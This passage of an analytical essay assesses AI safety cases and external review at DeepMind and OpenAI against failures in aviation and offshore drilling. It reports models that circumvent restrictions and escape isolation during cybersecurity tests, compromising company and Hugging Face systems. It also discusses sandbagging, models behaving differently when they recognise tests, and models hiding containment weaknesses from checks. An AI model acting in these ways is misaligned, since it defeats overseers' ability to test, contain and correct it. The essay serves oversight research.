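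DeepMind listed several defeaters, or reasons to doubt its safety case, and said the case would still hold in the near future. It did not estimate how large those doubts were or explain why it accepted them. DeepMind did publish them, whereas BAE Systems hid how many questions it had left open in its work on the Nimrod.

The safety case also didn't state when it should be withdrawn. This omission matters more for AI than for an aircraft, because the argument depends on the model lacking certain abilities, and developers are trying to increase some of them. For example, understanding its own situation makes a model more useful to customers.

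The reviewers praised DeepMind for its clear structure and thoughtful tests, and for making the tests public. They thought it had been unusually open about its doubts, and said the gaps reflected the state of the whole field. DeepMind played a small part in the review: it clarified the main claim before the work began and had a chance to comment on a draft.

### Reviewers with more access

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's risk reports in 2025 and 2026. Barrett and colleagues call this the closest work to their own, except that they had much less contact with the developer.

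The reviewers lost time because they were outside DeepMind. They had to work out for themselves how the system might cause harm and what it consisted of, although DeepMind may already have had documents on both. They say that with closer contact they could have rejected the safety case early and asked for the missing material. Unlike a reviewer inside the company, they could not find out whether a hazard analysis existed, only that DeepMind had not published one with its paper.

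Reviewing from outside a company also has an advantage, because a reviewer who works inside depends on the company for almost everything. DeepMind did not choose these reviewers, and it could not stop them by withdrawing access because they worked from a public document.

OpenAI is testing an arrangement in which assessors work inside the company. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, it named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the first assessors. OpenAI's protocols cover conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) describes a public dispute about scope within three weeks. Apollo was supposed to have six evaluators inside the company for four months. Apollo's head of research said OpenAI had limited them to "one part of one model's training", which OpenAI called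 a mischaracterisation.

Outsiders cannot yet tell who is right. If Apollo is right, its evaluators could work carefully and still miss a danger elsewhere in training, much as the offshore safety regulator at Montara inspected the rig but left the well to another department.

### Which of the old failures have already appeared

In this table, "observed" means the weakness has appeared in frontier AI, whether or not it led to harm, and "plausible" means the conditions for it exist.

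| Failure | Earlier example | In frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| The developer writes the argument and judges it | Boeing's certification unit | Observed |
| Evidence about an old system supports a new one | The 737's angle-of-attack sensor | Observed |
| Nobody has adequately tested a barrier | The cement at Montara | Observed |
| A hazard falls between two assessments | The Nimrod's duct and refuelling equipment | Observed |
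| Deadlines weaken the argument | BP's evacuation studies | Plausible |
| Too few people can judge it | The Northern Territory's one official | Plausible |
| Staff fear the consequences of objecting | Boeing's 2016 survey | Plausible |
| A long clean record discourages checking | The Nimrod's thirty years of flying | Absent |
| Consultants who do not know the system write the argument | Military safety cases before 2009 | Absent from the DeepMind case |

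DeepMind's staff wrote the safety case for DeepMind's model, and OpenAI's leaders decide whether to accept OpenAI's arguments. Self-assessment is normal for a first draft, since outsiders know less about the model, but it becomes dangerous when the company also makes the final judgement.

In one case, existing tests missed a problem in a new model. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that could work alone for very long periods. Earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often looked for a way around it. OpenAI noticed this behaviour because it had limited and monitored the model's use among staff. It then paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures and restored limited access. A safety case that relied on the old tests would have been wrong about the new model, but the monitoring worked as a second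 line of defence.

DeepMind has a rule with a similar weakness. If a model stays below an alert threshold, the company assumes that any model it develops before the next regular round of tests will stay below the dangerous level. This is reasonable if abilities grow slowly and the threshold leaves enough margin, but one new model could improve by more than that margin.

Isolation is the clearest case of a barrier that failed. OpenAI acknowledges in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that during internal cybersecurity tests in 2026, its models got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of its research infrastructure and parts of the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI has since stopped giving models live internet access during frontier training, and it can halt a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

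DeepMind's safety framework separates misuse by people, AI research that speeds up AI development, and misalignment, in which a model's goals differ from its developers'. Barrett and colleagues point out that nobody assesses combinations of these risks, such as a criminal using a model that is also scheming. They also think ordinary unreliability could cause severe harm.

Developers are under pressure to release models quickly, but there is less evidence of how this affects their safety arguments. The reviewers thought developers would want a much quicker review than theirs, which took three months. However, OpenAI says its stricter requirements are slowing its releases, so developers do not always give in to the pressure.

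The supply of reviewers looks small, though nobody seems to have counted them. METR reviews Anthropic's reports and is also one of OpenAI's four embedded assessors. People also move between reviewers and developers. Mikita Balesni helped found Apollo before joining OpenAI, and Jasmine Wang led a team at Britain's AI institute before co-leading OpenAI's safety cases programme.

OpenAI dismissed both of them in the autumn of 2026, along with a colleague, Tomek Korbak. In a letter to the company's oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the three denied wrongdoing and wrote that former colleagues had become afraid to speak. They have an obvious interest in how people see their dismissal. But if they are right, that fear would weaken the dissent report in particular, because a frightened author can fill one with minor objections.

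The failures in the last two rows are absent, but the reasons are not reassuring. Companies replace frontier models too quickly for any to build up a thirty-year record. DeepMind knew its model well, but its argument still had a premise with little evidence.

### When the system can recognise the test

Unlike a fuel coupling, an AI model may behave better if it recognises that it is being tested. Bu reports that OpenAI tells staff in its guidelines to track this. A model might also do badly on purpose to hide an ability, which researchers call "sandbagging". Barrett and colleagues objected that DeepMind had not ruled this out for Gemini.

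Suppose a model completes 3,000 test tasks without a harmful action. By the rule of three, harmful actions should occur in fewer than about one task in 1,000, provided that the tests resemble real use. But if the model can tell tests from real use, the record shows only how it behaves in tests, and another 30,000 tests of the same kind would not help.

Sandbagging would also undermine DeepMind's use of two sets of tests. In the invented figures above, the second premise was 96% likely because the two doubts were independent. If there were a 10% chance that the model has both abilities and deliberately failed both sets, that figure would fall to about 86%. A model that could do this convincingly might well have the stealth and awareness that the tests were meant to detect.

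One partial remedy is to read the reasoning that many models write out before they answer or act. Korbak and colleagues say that developers are losing this ability to monitor frontier models, and that companies should not make changes that reduce it further while they rely on it for safety.

Models also help produce the evidence about themselves. Bu reports that OpenAI wants AI agents to find and repair faulty training tasks, and OpenAI says its strongest models continually test its containment. This helps because people could not check so much material by hand, and a capable model may find a hole that a person would miss. But a model that aimed to keep a way out of containment would have a reason not to report it. Even an honest model may have the same blind spots as the model it checks, as the EPR's two computer systems might have shared a fault.

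The review of DeepMind's case describes how this could build up over time. A model could deliberately weaken the company's safeguards, or staff could come to rely on it too heavily and stop checking. A later model could then exploit the weakness. This route to harm is plausible, but nobody is known to have observed it.

### Whether the comparison with older industries holds

Some critics think safety cases cannot yet work for advanced AI. In *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (2026), Long, who studies with the safety engineers at York, explains that an engineer must first decide what belongs to the system, what environment it will work in and how people are meant to use it. He argues that anyone who tries this with a highly capable AI system quickly runs into unsolved scientific problems. The patrol boat's designers could say that it would work in coastal waters, but someone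 who releases a general-purpose model cannot list everything people will ask it to do.

AI developers also lack accident records. Boeing could use the 737's long service record to estimate how often an angle-of-attack sensor failed. No frontier model has a comparable history, and lessons from one model may not apply to the next.

*Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) objects to a proposal in which outside auditors could halt a company's development until it produced a convincing safety case. Westover thinks nobody knows, even in theory, how to show that a model capable of serious harm is safe. Auditors would therefore have to rely on judgements with no principled basis, under heavy pressure to let companies continue, and would end up approving dangerous work. He also thinks that blocking a dangerous release may come too late, because thieves could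 already have stolen the model or the methods behind it.

Westover predicts something close to paper safety, and the Nimrod case gives his prediction some support. As a stopgap, he would prefer fixed limits, such as a ban on using AI models less than six months old for AI research. A regulator could enforce such a limit without judging an argument, but it would apply equally to safe and dangerous models. Australia's old list of well standards had the same advantage and disadvantage. Westover accepts that an ideal system would rely on a competent body's overall judgement, but he doesn't think people could agree on such a system or write it into law.

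Other critics blame the way AI researchers have borrowed the method. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) argues that many AI safety cases start when the model is finished and conclude that it is safe because tests found nothing wrong. It points out that aircraft engines are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout the design, not merely because they pass tests at the end. An AI developer would have to show how it chose training data and methods to reduce a danger. Feakins et al. warn that an argument without this work behind it could become paper safety. They add that researchers justify AI safety cases by their use in other industries, and that this justification fails if researchers adopt the name without the methods used there.

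Feakins and colleagues quote Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who thinks developers should concentrate on collecting evidence because safety cases have bad effects on how people reason. They reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risks throughout development. As with Leveson's critique, who is right depends on what typical companies produce, and too few AI safety cases have been published to judge.

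Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* that David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned and argued that AI companies should operate like nuclear plants. The nuclear industry's formal safeguards can also fail when the regulator is weak, as happened at Fukushima.

The lack of settled science is a strong objection to precise claims, such as a one in a million chance of disaster, but a weaker one to the basic work of defining terms and checking evidence. The reviewers of DeepMind's case did not need a theory of intelligence to notice that "severe harm" was undefined, or that little evidence supported the comparison with employees. Those faults were as easy to check as the missing fire suppression system on the Nimrod. Correcting them would make an AI safety case clearer, though it might also show that the developer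 cannot yet support the main claim.

### The White House deadlines

On 3 December 2026 the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December (Reuters, 2026, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The deadlines implement voluntary commitments from September, so the arrangement is not a safety case regime.

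Koch (2026), who helps AI whistleblowers, had criticised the general approach in October in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, arguing that the dismissals at OpenAI exposed the risks of self-policing. Outside auditors would answer part of that criticism if they had access to the information they needed and could publish their findings.

The companies have only four weeks to hire auditors, and they may have to do so before they know the minimum standards. Barrett's team took three months to produce one round of comments on one argument about one model. An auditor in a hurry could more easily check that a company has a safety team and procedures than test whether its claims about a model are true.

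If AI companies choose and pay their own auditors, they will have the same influence over them that polluting plants in Gujarat had over theirs. The central fund that paid auditors in the Gujarat trial would be easy to copy, but assigning them at random requires a pool of competent auditors, and METR can't review every company.
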